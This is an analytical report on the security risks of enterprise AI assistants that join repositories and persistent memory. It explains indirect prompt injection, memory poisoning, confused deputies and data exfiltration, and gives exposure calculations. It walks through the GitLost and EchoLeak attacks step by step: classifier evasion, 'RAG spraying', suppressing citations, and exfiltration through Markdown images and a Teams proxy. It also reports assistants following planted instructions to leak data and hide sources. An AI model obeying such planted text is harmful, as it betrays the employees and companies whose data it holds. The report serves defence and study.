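# Security risks of aggregated AI memory: prompt injection, data leakage and memory manipulation in enterprise assistants

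## What an enterprise assistant with memory stores, reads and can do

An enterprise assistant is an AI system that uses an organisation's own data to answer questions and carry out tasks for an employee. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and the Team and Enterprise versions of Anthropic's Claude. These assistants read from repositories, meaning any data store they can reach, such as a mailbox, document library, chat archive, customer database or code host. They can also keep persistent memory, which is information kept after a session ends and used in later ones.

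Companies buy these systems because the combination saves work. An employee no longer has to search five places for one answer or explain her job again each day. But much of the text in a company's repositories comes from outside, including customers' emails, suppliers' documents and bug reports from strangers. The language models inside these assistants sometimes follow instructions in such text as if the employee had typed them, which gives whoever wrote the text some use of the employee's access. If the assistant also stores what it read, the effect can outlast the session. The damage depends on which stores the assistant searches, whose permissions it uses, what it saves and who can erase it.

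### One request, from question to memory

Suppose a purchasing manager asks her AI assistant what the company agreed with its packaging supplier about late deliveries, and asks for a draft reply to the supplier's last email. A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, composes the answer. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each encoded as a number) and produces further tokens one at a time. On its own, the model has no access to the company's files and no record of yesterday's conversation. Ordinary software around the model has to supply all the relevant text each time, and this text is called the context.

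The context usually starts with the system prompt, standing instructions in which the vendor or the company specifies what the assistant is for, what it should refuse and which tools it has. A tool is a software function that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format, for example to search a mailbox or create a calendar entry. The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the context for the model to use.

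Next comes the search. Microsoft calls this step grounding: Copilot takes the user's prompt and adds text from input files or other content it has found before anything goes to the model. Assistants commonly run such searches partly on keywords and partly on embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes for a passage, in such a way that passages close in meaning get similar lists. The system computes one for the question too, and scores each stored passage by cosine similarity,

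$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The highest-scoring passages go into the context. This is how a question about late deliveries can turn up a contract clause on penalties for delayed shipment. The score depends on subject matter alone, so a passage from a stranger ranks as high as one from the legal department if it is on the same topic.

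An assistant needs credentials and a link, called a connector, to read or change data in a repository. Microsoft describes how the connectors of competing assistants usually reach its services. The employee signs in and consents to the application, and the outside service receives access tokens (digital keys, unrelated to the tokens of a language model) that let it query the files the employee can open. Some connectors fetch data on demand, while others copy it into the vendor's own index to make searching faster, which gives the company a second store to protect. Microsoft has a commercial interest in pointing out that data leaves its cloud this way, but its description of the mechanism is accurate.

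The context now holds the system prompt, some stored memories about the manager, the contract clause, the supplier's email and her question. The model produces an answer or another tool call, and this loop may run several times before a draft appears on her screen. With a suitable tool, the assistant could also send the drafted email. It may even act when she isn't using it. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes scheduled tasks that start when an event occurs and work through a connected app. These tasks are off by default for Enterprise customers.

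Finally, the assistant writes to memory. It might store that this manager handles packaging and likes short replies. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory benchmark built at Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, models the whole process as a repeated cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing. Each session starts with a fresh context and a few retrieved memories. When the session ends, the memory system receives a record of the request, the assistant's messages, its tool calls and everything the tools returned. In the example, that record includes the full text of the supplier's email, so some of the material for the manager's stored profile comes from an outsider.

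### Permission trimming

The standard safeguard against employees using an assistant to search everyone's files is permission trimming, which means the assistant retrieves only what the signed-in user may open. Microsoft applies this to the semantic index that Copilot searches and to the Microsoft Graph, the interface to a customer's mail, files and calendars. Copilot returns the contents of an encrypted document only if the user has at least the right to view it.

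Trimming works only as well as the permissions it relies on. Microsoft warns that employees who change departments but keep their old access rights will find the old department's data in Copilot's answers. Before Copilot, they would have had to remember that the folder containing that data existed.

For the attacks in this field, the more important limitation of trimming is that it checks whether the manager may read a text, but not who wrote it. An email from a stranger passes the check because it is in her own mailbox and she has every right to open it. Administrators can also let in more text from outside. Google's *Manage web app features* lists a switch that lets Gemini Enterprise users search Google Drive documents from outside their organisation.

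### Memory as a store, a write function and a retrieval function

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a workshop paper from Huawei Canada and the University of Waterloo, define a memory system as a triple $(S, W, R)$. $S$ is the persistent store. $W$ is the write function, which turns a context into an update to the store. $R$ is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some subset of the stored entries. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, use nearly the same parts to write down what happens across two sessions. With their symbol for the store changed to $S$, a request $U$ (the user's question plus any attached document) first changes the store,

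$$S' = S \cup W(U, S),$$

and a later request $U'$ then gets the answer

$$y = G\big(U',\, R(U', S')\big),$$

where $G$ is the language model. The document from the first session is absent from the second equation. All that remains of it is whatever $W$ extracted, and unless $S$ also holds a record of where each entry came from and who could have influenced it (its provenance), nothing distinguishes a fact the manager stated from one that a stranger planted. Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust mechanism for keeping such a record.

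The union sign oversimplifies memory because a union only adds entries. Microsoft says that Copilot also merges related memories and updates outdated ones. Yang and colleagues allow for this by defining the write step as any operation on the old store and the session record, including rewriting and linking. One stored sentence can then come from several sources, which makes it harder to trace or remove cleanly.

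Dash and colleagues sort the contents of $S$ into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or her surroundings, such as her role or the supplier's payment terms. Experience memory records past actions and their results, so that the assistant can repeat what worked. Procedural memory holds reusable sequences of steps, which the assistant loads and carries out for matching tasks. Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it governs execution directly. That seems right, although the types overlap more than their labels suggest. Google's *Configure personalization and memory* gives an example of a saved memory that directs all new proposals for a project to one named reviewer. This entry looks like a fact about the project, but it works as a standing instruction that includes an email address.

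Systems also differ in who does the writing. In one design the model itself calls a memory tool during the conversation, and the user may see it happen: Copilot shows a notice when it has saved something. In the other, a separate manager program observes the conversation and decides what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues take Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an assistant, as their example, and they point out a security cost. The manager works asynchronously, so a defence that watches the live conversation has no write to intercept, and the hostile text is already in by the time the manager runs. Commercial products can mix the two designs. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process in ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", that picks useful information out of past chats without any request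 to save it. (Dash and colleagues divide writing more finely, into four channels.)

### What current products remember

Vendor documents from 2026 describe four different memory arrangements. Microsoft covers Copilot in an FAQ for administrators. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes what memory can draw on under different plans, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* does the same for Claude. Google's page on personalisation gives the main facts about Gemini Enterprise.

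| Product | What feeds memory | Default for a company | How long it lasts | What administrators can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved items, chat history, custom instructions | On | Saved items: until the user deletes them. Details from chats: change over time | Switch it off; search, export and delete most entries. No power to restrict what enters |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Past chats, saved items, custom instructions, library files, connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region | The newer "improved memory" is off in regulated workspaces; no general default stated | Saved items: until deletion, with logs for up to 30 days more | Set memory permissions by role |
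| Claude Team and Enterprise | Chats, and tasks in the cloud version of Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegated work | Off | Entries remain after the chat behind them is gone | Switch it on; switching it off erases everyone's entries |
| Gemini Enterprise | Conversations, saved items, connected email, calendar and documents | On | No period stated | Switch it off for all users; choose which sources users can connect |

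In all four products, memory is mainly tied to individual users. Microsoft keeps each user's memories in a hidden folder in their Exchange mailbox. In ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations, memories belong to one account and do not transfer to colleagues, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. However, an employee who merges a personal ChatGPT account into the Business workspace brings its memories along. The role settings for ChatGPT Enterprise include a "Use shared memory" switch, but OpenAI's settings page does not define the term.

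The range of sources is growing. Microsoft has announced a "communication memory" that summarises an employee's communications across channels, in a notice reproduced in itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*. Microsoft (2025) schedules the general release of Copilot's chat-history memory for mid-September 2026. Gemini Enterprise already draws insights from connected Outlook mail and OneDrive files. These sources contain other people's words, which are mostly absent from a list of things the employee asked the assistant to remember.

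Deletion is where an administrator's expectations are most likely to fail. Removing a chat does not remove a saved memory that came from it, in Copilot or in ChatGPT. Claude's entries likewise survive when their chat expires, even though Anthropic also says that memory follows the organisation's chat retention policy; the older design, which some Enterprise customers may still have, did drop deleted conversations from its summary. Switching memory off has opposite effects in different products. At Anthropic an owner who does it permanently destroys all entries for the whole organisation. At Microsoft the saved memories stay where they are and Copilot merely stops applying them, while details inferred from chat history disappear after 30 days. Microsoft adds that retention rules set in Purview, its compliance product, do not apply to Copilot memory at all, so a company that deletes chats after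 three months still keeps what Copilot noted down from them. (The Gemini app in Google Workspace, which is separate from Gemini Enterprise, does have an automatic limit for conversations: 18 months by default, according to Google.)

An investigator who suspects a false memory would have little evidence to work with. Purview's audit log does not record memory actions in Copilot. Anthropic logs an owner's use of the organisation-wide switch, but not members' edits to their own memories. Owners cannot open an individual's entries in the product, although data exports include them. ChatGPT can list sources under an answer, such as a past chat or email that contributed to it, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor.

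### Why a document can act as a command

Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend. Microsoft distinguishes two forms. In the direct form, the user types the manipulative instruction. In the indirect form, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection, the instruction is in outside content that the assistant reads, such as hidden text in a SharePoint file. If an employee asks an innocent question and the search retrieves that file, the model can follow the hidden instruction without the employee ever seeing it.

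The weakness arises because, as Dash and colleagues put it, the model receives everything as one flattened sequence of tokens, with no structural line between instructions and data. Developers insert markers that label the system prompt, the user's turn and tool results, and they train models to give these different weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the model's response to them is learned, with exceptions nobody can list in advance. Databases largely solved a similar problem by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command, but a language model receives both through the same input.

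Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not help either, because employees want some of them followed, as when they ask the assistant to "set up my laptop using the steps in the IT guide." The assistant has to work out whether the user would endorse a particular instruction, and for that it needs to know where the text came from. Dash and colleagues list as a second weakness that the model cannot reliably determine which source a passage came from once text from several sources shares a context.

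Memory prolongs the consequences of an attack. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents the user's preferences and asks for outgoing invoices to go to a certain address. An assistant without memory that follows the instruction may leak one invoice, but one with memory may store it as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context.

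### The usual attacker

Most research on these attacks assumes an outsider with limited capabilities. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the product's public documentation and place text where the assistant will come across it, in an email, a web page or a shared document. Anyone with an email account can do this. Their attacker cannot read or change the memory store, alter the system prompt, pose as the user or observe the model's reasoning, and does not know which model the company runs. Pulipaka and colleagues also assume that the attacker is absent from the later conversation in which the false memory takes effect.

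Such an attacker succeeds through memory only if $W$ writes the hostile content to the store, $R$ selects it in a later session, and the model then acts on it. Researchers measure each step separately. The injection rate is the share of attempts in which the content reaches memory, and the retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which it returns to the context. Both rates come from experiments that favour the attacker, because the assistant always reads the hostile document. An email that no search retrieves has no effect, and the benchmarks do not measure how often that happens in a real company.

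Dash and colleagues also explicitly exclude attackers who act as users, attackers with privileged access, and any arrangement in which several users share one memory store. Those exclusions are reasonable for a personal assistant. However, a company has disgruntled employees, stolen passwords and administrators with export rights, and stored memory can leak in some ways that don't require an outsider.

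## Why joining repositories and memory widens the impact of a compromise

A company could give its purchasing manager five separate assistants, one each for mail, documents, chat, customer records and code. A hostile email that took over the mail assistant would then expose only her mailbox. If a single assistant connects to all five repositories, the same email can also expose the contracts and the customer list, and a hostile comment in the code host can expose her mail. Joining repositories therefore adds places where hostile text can enter and increases the data an attacker can reach from each one. Persistent memory can also make the compromise last longer.

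### A simple model of exposure

A short hypothetical calculation shows how extra entry points and extra reach combine. Its inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates.

Let a company have $n$ repositories. Repository $i$ holds data worth $v_i$, and over a year an attacker has a chance $p_i$ of a successful injection through it. If each repository has its own assistant, a success costs the company only that repository, and the average loss is

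$$L_{\text{separate}}=\sum_i p_i v_i .$$

With one joined assistant, a success anywhere costs everything. All the attempts fail with probability $\prod_i(1-p_i)$, so the average loss is

$$L_{\text{joined}}=\Big[1-\prod_i(1-p_i)\Big]\sum_i v_i .$$

Suppose five repositories are worth 1 each, and each has a 2% chance of being attacked successfully. With separate assistants, the average loss is 5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.10. With a joined assistant, one successful attack exposes all five repositories. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.096, so the average loss is about 5 × 0.096 = 0.48. In general, when the chances are small and equal, joining multiplies the average loss by roughly the number of repositories.

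The chance of a compromise in a given year is 9.6% whether the five assistants are separate or joined. Joining them increases the damage a compromise does, and it affects the worst case far more than the average. The chance of losing everything in the same year rises from 0.02⁵, about three in a billion, with separate assistants to 9.6% with a joined one.

Real repositories differ widely in $p_i$. Anyone can write to a mailbox, but hardly any outsider can write to a payroll database. Suppose $p_i$ is 0.10 for the mailbox and zero for the other four repositories. The average loss is still 0.10 with separate assistants, but it is 0.50 with the joined one. Joining exposes the payroll data, which no injection could reach before, to the mailbox's 10% risk. This case is probably the closest to how companies are harmed in practice.

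The figure for the joined case assumes that the entries succeed or fail independently, that every entry reaches everything, and that the attacker always gets the data out. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| Case | Separate assistants | Joined assistant |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| One hostile text works in every repository or in none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
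| Each entry reaches its own repository and one other | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The way out is open only half the time | 0.05 | 0.24 |

If the same malicious text works on either all five separate assistants or none of them, joining them does not change the average impact, because a successful attack would have compromised all five anyway. Limiting what an assistant can reach reduces the impact a great deal, which is a reason to switch on only the connectors a task needs or to split memory into compartments. Blocking the routes by which data can leave reduces the impact by the same proportion whether the assistants are joined or separate. But joining can also create such a route. A code assistant that cannot send anything outside the company gains that ability once it is part of an assistant that also handles mail.

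The formula leaves out one effect that would reduce the company's risk. An assistant that searches five repositories chooses from more passages when filling its context, so it may retrieve any given hostile email less often.

### When the combination is worth more than its parts

The model adds up the values of the repositories. This is wrong when a collection is more sensitive than any item in it, which database security calls the aggregation problem. In a staff directory, for example, one person's extension and job title are harmless, but the complete list shows how a department is organised and whom to impersonate.

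This problem arises when an enterprise assistant draws on several repositories. Suppose the finance director's calendar shows three trips to the same small town, an invoice names a law firm that specialises in acquisitions, and the document library has a new folder with a code name. Many employees might be able to open each of these, and together they reveal a takeover. Access rights apply to single items, so no permission setting covers the combination.

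If the five repositories are worth 8 together but still 1 each on their own, the expected loss with them joined rises from 0.48 to about 0.77. The expected loss with them separate barely changes, because the attacker would need to compromise several at once, and the probability of compromising any particular pair is 0.0004. Joining them also saves the attacker the weeks of searching that stolen copies of five repositories used to require, because an attacker who controls the assistant can ask it a question and have it assemble the answer.

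### The confused deputy

The model assumes that an entry in one repository can reach another. This is possible for a reason that predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. Users could also name a file for their debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

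The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's request, and could not keep them apart. Hardy notes that the code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Noticing this would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler writes a file. In the same way, an automated job that summarises incoming mail may be harmless for a year, then become dangerous when an administrator adds a connector to the customer database, even though nobody has changed the job itself.

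Researchers now use the term for two different failures of AI assistants. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines one of them with a set $R$ of permitted pairs. The assistant is a confused deputy when

$$(\text{user},\text{resource})\notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (\text{assistant},\text{resource})\in R,$$

and it opens the resource for the user anyway. The paper's example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them, because the assistant has access to the personnel database for administrative work. Permission trimming cures this failure, since it makes the assistant use the employee's rights in place of its own.

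Permission trimming does not prevent the other failure. *Silent Egress* (2026) studies an attack in which a web page manipulates an assistant into misusing its legitimate authority. The assistant is clearly acting for the user, but what the user wanted is in doubt. Because the user is allowed to open the data, checking the user's permissions does not reveal the attack.

The confusion is harder to see when an assistant passes work to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, a task that requires only read access. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent hands that request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller's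 identity, but it can't detect that the request came from an email.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from any assistant with three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

Three connectors can together have all three properties even if none does alone. A document library supplies private data, a web search supplies untrusted content, and a chat tool that reaches guests outside the company provides a way to send data out. Each may have passed its own security review. Mail can have all three properties by itself, because the mailbox holds private correspondence, strangers can write to it, and the assistant may be able to send from it. *A2AS* (2025), a paper that proposes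 a defence, describes a scenario in which one hostile email contains instructions for an assistant to extract the customer list from the sales database and mail it to the attacker. The mail connector brings in the instructions and sends out the list, which the database connector supplies.

Willison points out that stolen data can leave in a request for a web page, an image that loads automatically or a link for the user to click, as well as in a message. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit with a single email.

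Willison's evidence is a list of 17 products and features, most of them from large vendors, in which researchers reported such thefts between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data had left by. The list supports the trifecta as a description of what goes wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed, which Willison puts only at "a very good chance" without giving a rate.

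His advice is to avoid the combination. An enterprise assistant that reads customers' emails, consults contracts and sends replies has all three properties by design, so following this advice would mean giving up some of its functions. The test also covers only data theft. An assistant that cannot send data out can still delete records or store a false payment address.

### GitLost

In July 2026 Noma Security, which sells security products for AI systems, published GitLost, an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. GitHub had offered this tool for software teams as a technical preview since February. GitHub hosts source code in what it also calls repositories ("code repositories" here). A workflow is a text file that describes in plain language what an AI agent should do when something happens in a code repository, such as someone filing an issue (a bug report or request). Expert Insights' *Researchers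 Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma attacked the live product but used its own code repositories as the victim.

The attack went as follows.

1. Noma set up a workflow in a public code repository. It started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and text, and answered with a comment. Noma also gave it a token that could read other code repositories of the same organisation, including a private one.
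2. Playing the attacker, Noma opened an issue in the public code repository. It looked like a follow-up from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Among its routine items was a request for the contents of a file in the private code repository.
3. Someone assigned the issue, which started the workflow. In the demonstration the researchers did this themselves, according to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, an account by a website about AI connectors that examined Noma's published files.
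4. The agent treated the whole issue as its task. It fetched the README, the introductory file, from both the public and the private code repository.
5. The agent wrote both into its answer, and a separate job posted the answer as a public comment.

Outsiders cannot file issues in an organisation's private code repositories, so a stranger has almost no chance of injecting anything there, but anyone can file one in the public repository. Because the token covered both, it exposed the private data to the public repository's risk, as the mailbox did for payroll in the model. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Sasi Levi, who leads research at Noma, describes the same mismatch between where the agent has permissions and where its inputs come from.

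GitHub had planned for hostile text, and its *Under the hood* (2026) says that agents must consume untrusted inputs and therefore need new guardrails. The agent in the demonstration had read-only access and could publish only a comment. But the publishing rules covered the type of action and not its content, as MCP Directory notes, so nothing in the configuration checked whether an approved comment contained text from another code repository. A guardrail in the model refused the hidden request when Noma made it in isolation, but adding one ordinary linking word made the model treat the request as part of a task already under way.

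The leaked file was a few words long, and the private code repository was a test. Several developers objected that the leak did not reveal a flaw in GitHub, because the researchers had created the broad token by hand and given it to the agent. GitHub's documentation partly supports them. According to *Cross-Repository Operations*, a workflow can by default read its own repository and all public ones, but needs extra authorisation to read other private ones. Once a team supplies a token for that, however, the setting that limits which repositories the agent may read defaults to everything the token can reach. A team that needs one additional repository and reuses an organisation-wide token therefore lets the agent read every repository the token can reach, unless somebody narrows the setting.

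MCP Directory responds to the objection by arguing that every demonstration has to set up the condition it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organisations have such a token in place. Its own answer, "more than zero," is a guess. GitLost proves that the route works but provides no data on how common the configuration is. Teams that didn't need to work across code repositories already had a safer choice. A month earlier, GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) had announced that workflows could run on a built-in token, which cannot access other repositories.

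GitHub had not changed the code when the attack became public. It also had not added the warning Noma proposed for the documentation about sharing keys between code repositories, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*.

### How far permission trimming limits the damage

A defender of enterprise assistants could argue that GitLost is the wrong comparison because its workflow ran on a standing token not tied to any employee, whereas assistants such as Copilot apply permission trimming. On this view, a compromise of the purchasing manager's assistant would expose at most what she can open herself.

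Limiting an assistant to its user's permissions is useful, because a compromised assistant in purchasing then cannot read the board's minutes if the manager can't. But an attacker can still reach any private data the user can read. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* recounts how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found in May 2025 that an issue in a public code repository could direct a developer's own assistant to that developer's private repositories. The assistant used GitHub's official connector and read what its user was entitled to read, so limiting it to the user's permissions would not have prevented the attack.

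In the model, trimming replaces each value $v_i$ with $f v_i$, where $f$ is the share of the repository, by value, that the employee can open. This factor appears in both formulas, so trimming reduces both losses without changing the ratio between them. If $f$ is 0.2, both losses fall to a fifth of what they were. The separate assistants then lose 0.02 on average and the joined one loses about 0.096, which is still almost five times as much.

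How much protection this gives depends on $f$, which varies between companies and between employees of the same company. A file count is a poor measure of $f$, because one payroll sheet open to all staff can matter more than a million trivial files. $f$ is higher when people keep old access rights after changing departments, a problem Microsoft warns about. Before connecting the assistant, a company should estimate $f$ by checking its permission records for the most sensitive items that a few typical accounts can open.

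A stricter rule would give the agent no permission that the writer of the text lacks. MCP Directory quotes a commenter who proposes this for GitLost. The stranger who filed the issue could not open the private code repository, so under this rule the agent couldn't have either. The rule suits an agent that answers the public, but not the purchasing manager, who wants her assistant to compare a supplier's email with a contract that the supplier isn't allowed to see in full.

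### What memory adds

Nothing in the model so far depends on time. Suppose a successful injection exposes data worth $v$ in the session where it happens. If the assistant also stores the hostile instruction, and the instruction returns in a share $r$ of the next $N$ sessions, each with new data of the same worth, the total becomes

$$v\,(1+rN).$$

With an invented retrieval rate of 0.25 and 40 later sessions, the total loss is 11 times the original loss. It includes some data created after the hostile email arrived. The total stops growing when someone deletes the memory entry or the assistant stops acting on it, and it overstates the loss if later sessions expose the same data again. The same calculation applies to the redirected invoices in the last section.

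Shared memory can also undo the separation a company has set up between its assistants. If five assistants have separate connectors but write to the same memory, hostile text from the mailbox can reach the code assistant as a stored preference, even though the administrator's diagram shows the assistants as separate.

Memories can also lose the access restrictions of the files they came from. Suppose the manager asks about a restricted file on a dispute with the packaging supplier, and the assistant saves a note in her personal memories that the company intends to end the contract in March. The file has a list of permitted readers, which the note inherits only if the write function copies it. Six months later she moves to another department and loses access to the file. She can no longer retrieve it from the document library, but a search of her memories still returns the note, because the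 system checks that the memory is hers and has no record of where it came from.

A sound rule for the label is easy to state. If an entry $m$ draws on documents $d_1,\dots,d_k$, its permitted readers should be at most those who may read every one of them:

$$\text{readers}(m)\subseteq\bigcap_{j=1}^{k}\text{readers}(d_j).$$

The system also has to recompute this when permissions change, so each memory must link back to all its sources, including those of entries merged into it. Even the intersection can give too many people access, because the takeover in the earlier example can be inferred from documents that many of the same people can open.

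If only one employee uses a memory, a lost label matters mainly when her rights change or when the assistant puts the note in a draft to someone else. A memory shared by several people is riskier. One attack in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) takes only two steps: one user tells an agent a secret, and another asks the agent for it.

A summary can lose its access label and still contain an attacker's instruction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which agents summarise a compromised tool's output for colleagues and a partner organisation. The summary includes the hostile instruction, but recipients see it as a note from a trusted colleague's agent.

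### Measurements of how far a compromise spreads

To test directly whether joining repositories widens the impact of a compromise, researchers could run the same attacks on the same model in two setups, one assistant with five connectors and five assistants with one each, and compare how much data is lost. Two laboratory studies from 2026 measure related quantities under the name "blast radius".

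*CARI* (2026) measures spread from one attacker to many users. A malicious developer controls a backend service that ten other developers' coding agents contact during their assigned tasks. The blast radius is the share of the ten agents that the attacker compromises, averaged over 15 repetitions per model. It was 84.7% with GPT-5.4-mini, 98.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.7% with Codestral-2508. Every agent in the experiment contacts the hostile service by design, so these rates leave out the chance of contact, which $p_i$ in the model includes. They also count people affected rather than repositories reached, and a compromise at a company could affect many people but reach few repositories, or the reverse.

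*Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) comes closer to measuring reach. It tests 14 attack techniques on six systems that analyse data for their users, two of them commercial, and grades attacks that hijack a system on a five-level scale. The lowest level means that the attack had no effect, and each attack is graded by its most severe unauthorised effect. The scale ranks outcomes but does not measure how much worse one level is than the next, so it cannot supply the factor of five in the model. However, it could be applied to one assistant as its connectors are switched on one at a time, to show at which connector an attack begins to reach further.

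## How injected text makes an assistant send out data from connected repositories

To steal data from a company's repositories through its assistant, an outsider needs four things to happen. Hostile text has to enter something the assistant reads. Retrieval has to bring that text into the context along with private data. The model has to follow the instructions in the text. The data then has to leave through a link, an image, a web request or a tool call. GitLost followed this sequence, using a bug report to deliver the hostile text and a public comment to send out the data. Because the attack needs all four steps, a vendor can defend against it at any of them.

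Many assistants have no function for sending data to outsiders, but they can still leak it through the address of an image. When a browser loads an image, it sends the image's full address to the server, which usually records it in a log. Suppose the assistant answers the purchasing manager with an image whose address ends in the penalty rate from her supplier contract. Her browser requests the image to display the answer, and whoever runs the server can read the rate in the log, even if the image doesn't exist.

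### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract data with a single email. Aim Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June 2025. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists it as not exploited. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, by which they mean that it worked against a product in commercial use.

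An ordinary email was enough to get the hostile text in. Microsoft tried to block such text with a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them away from the main model. Aim's email got past it by addressing the instructions to the employee and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Ordinary business mail is full of requests, so a classifier strict enough to stop this email would probably stop many legitimate ones. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic attacks to train such classifiers on.

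For the attack to work, Copilot then had to pick this email out of a full mailbox when the employee asked about something else. Aim used a method Ravia calls "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual name for systems that search before they answer. Such systems commonly score each passage of a long document separately, so Aim wrote a long email with many sections. Each section repeated the same hostile instructions under a heading that promised a complete guide to some office topic, such as onboarding new staff or taking leave. A question about any of these topics could bring one of the sections into Copilot's context.

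To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one passage matches 3% of an employee's questions. Over 20 questions, the chance of retrieving it at least once is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If ten such passages on separate topics together match 30% of her questions, the chance of retrieving at least one rises to 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. Connecting more repositories may make an assistant less likely to retrieve any one hostile email, but spraying weakens that protection. Ravia reports that the assistant retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't give a retrieval rate.

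Aim had also considered making copies of a message with a few characters swapped or added. Such changes barely affect how a language model reads a text, but they can change its embedding a great deal. With one OpenAI embedding model, the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. An attacker could use altered copies to spread one message across many topics, but would need to know which embedding model the target uses. Aim didn't know which one Copilot used.

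Once a section of the email was in the context, the model followed its instructions to take the most sensitive information in the context and write it into a web address. Copilot normally cites its sources, a safeguard that would have shown the employee where the answer came from. But the email also contained an instruction never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out.

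The attacker could take anything in the context at that moment, including the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had retrieved from mail, files and chats, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and her organisation. The data exposed therefore depended on what the employee had asked. A question about parental leave might expose only some personnel guidance, while one about the supplier dispute would expose the contract. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could make Copilot access internal files. This goes slightly further than the attack Ravia describes, which took data already in the context.

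Aim's researchers spent most of their effort on getting the data out. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, which the chat window converts into formatted text, links and images. Microsoft's filter removed links to outside sites before the user could click them, but it did not recognise links written in Markdown's alternative form, which puts the address on a separate line. This gave Aim a working attack that needed one click from the user. The filter also missed images written in this form, and browsers load images without a click.

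Copilot's web page still had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on it. The list did include many of Microsoft's own services, some of which fetch other web addresses on request. Aim first found such a service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Microsoft Teams did not require this. The image address pointed to Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address with the stolen data in it.

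Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have prevented this, so customers depended entirely on Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes links and images written in the alternative notation from outside content.

### "Zero-click" and "LLM scope violation"

Aim called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application. The employee does not have to click a link or open the email, but she does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the hostile text. Reddy and Gujral list at least occasional use of Copilot among the conditions for the attack. "Zero-click" is a fair label if it means that the victim makes no mistake. Training employees to avoid strange links does not prevent the attack, because it relies on their normal use of an assistant their employer has bought.

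The claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability is weaker. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary that shares the title of Ravia's report, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia responds to such comparisons by arguing that the earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a hostile source or could steal only very restricted data. EchoLeak was therefore still new, but in a narrower sense. Reddy and Gujral's statement that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak is hard to support, since researchers had been demonstrating them on released products for two years.

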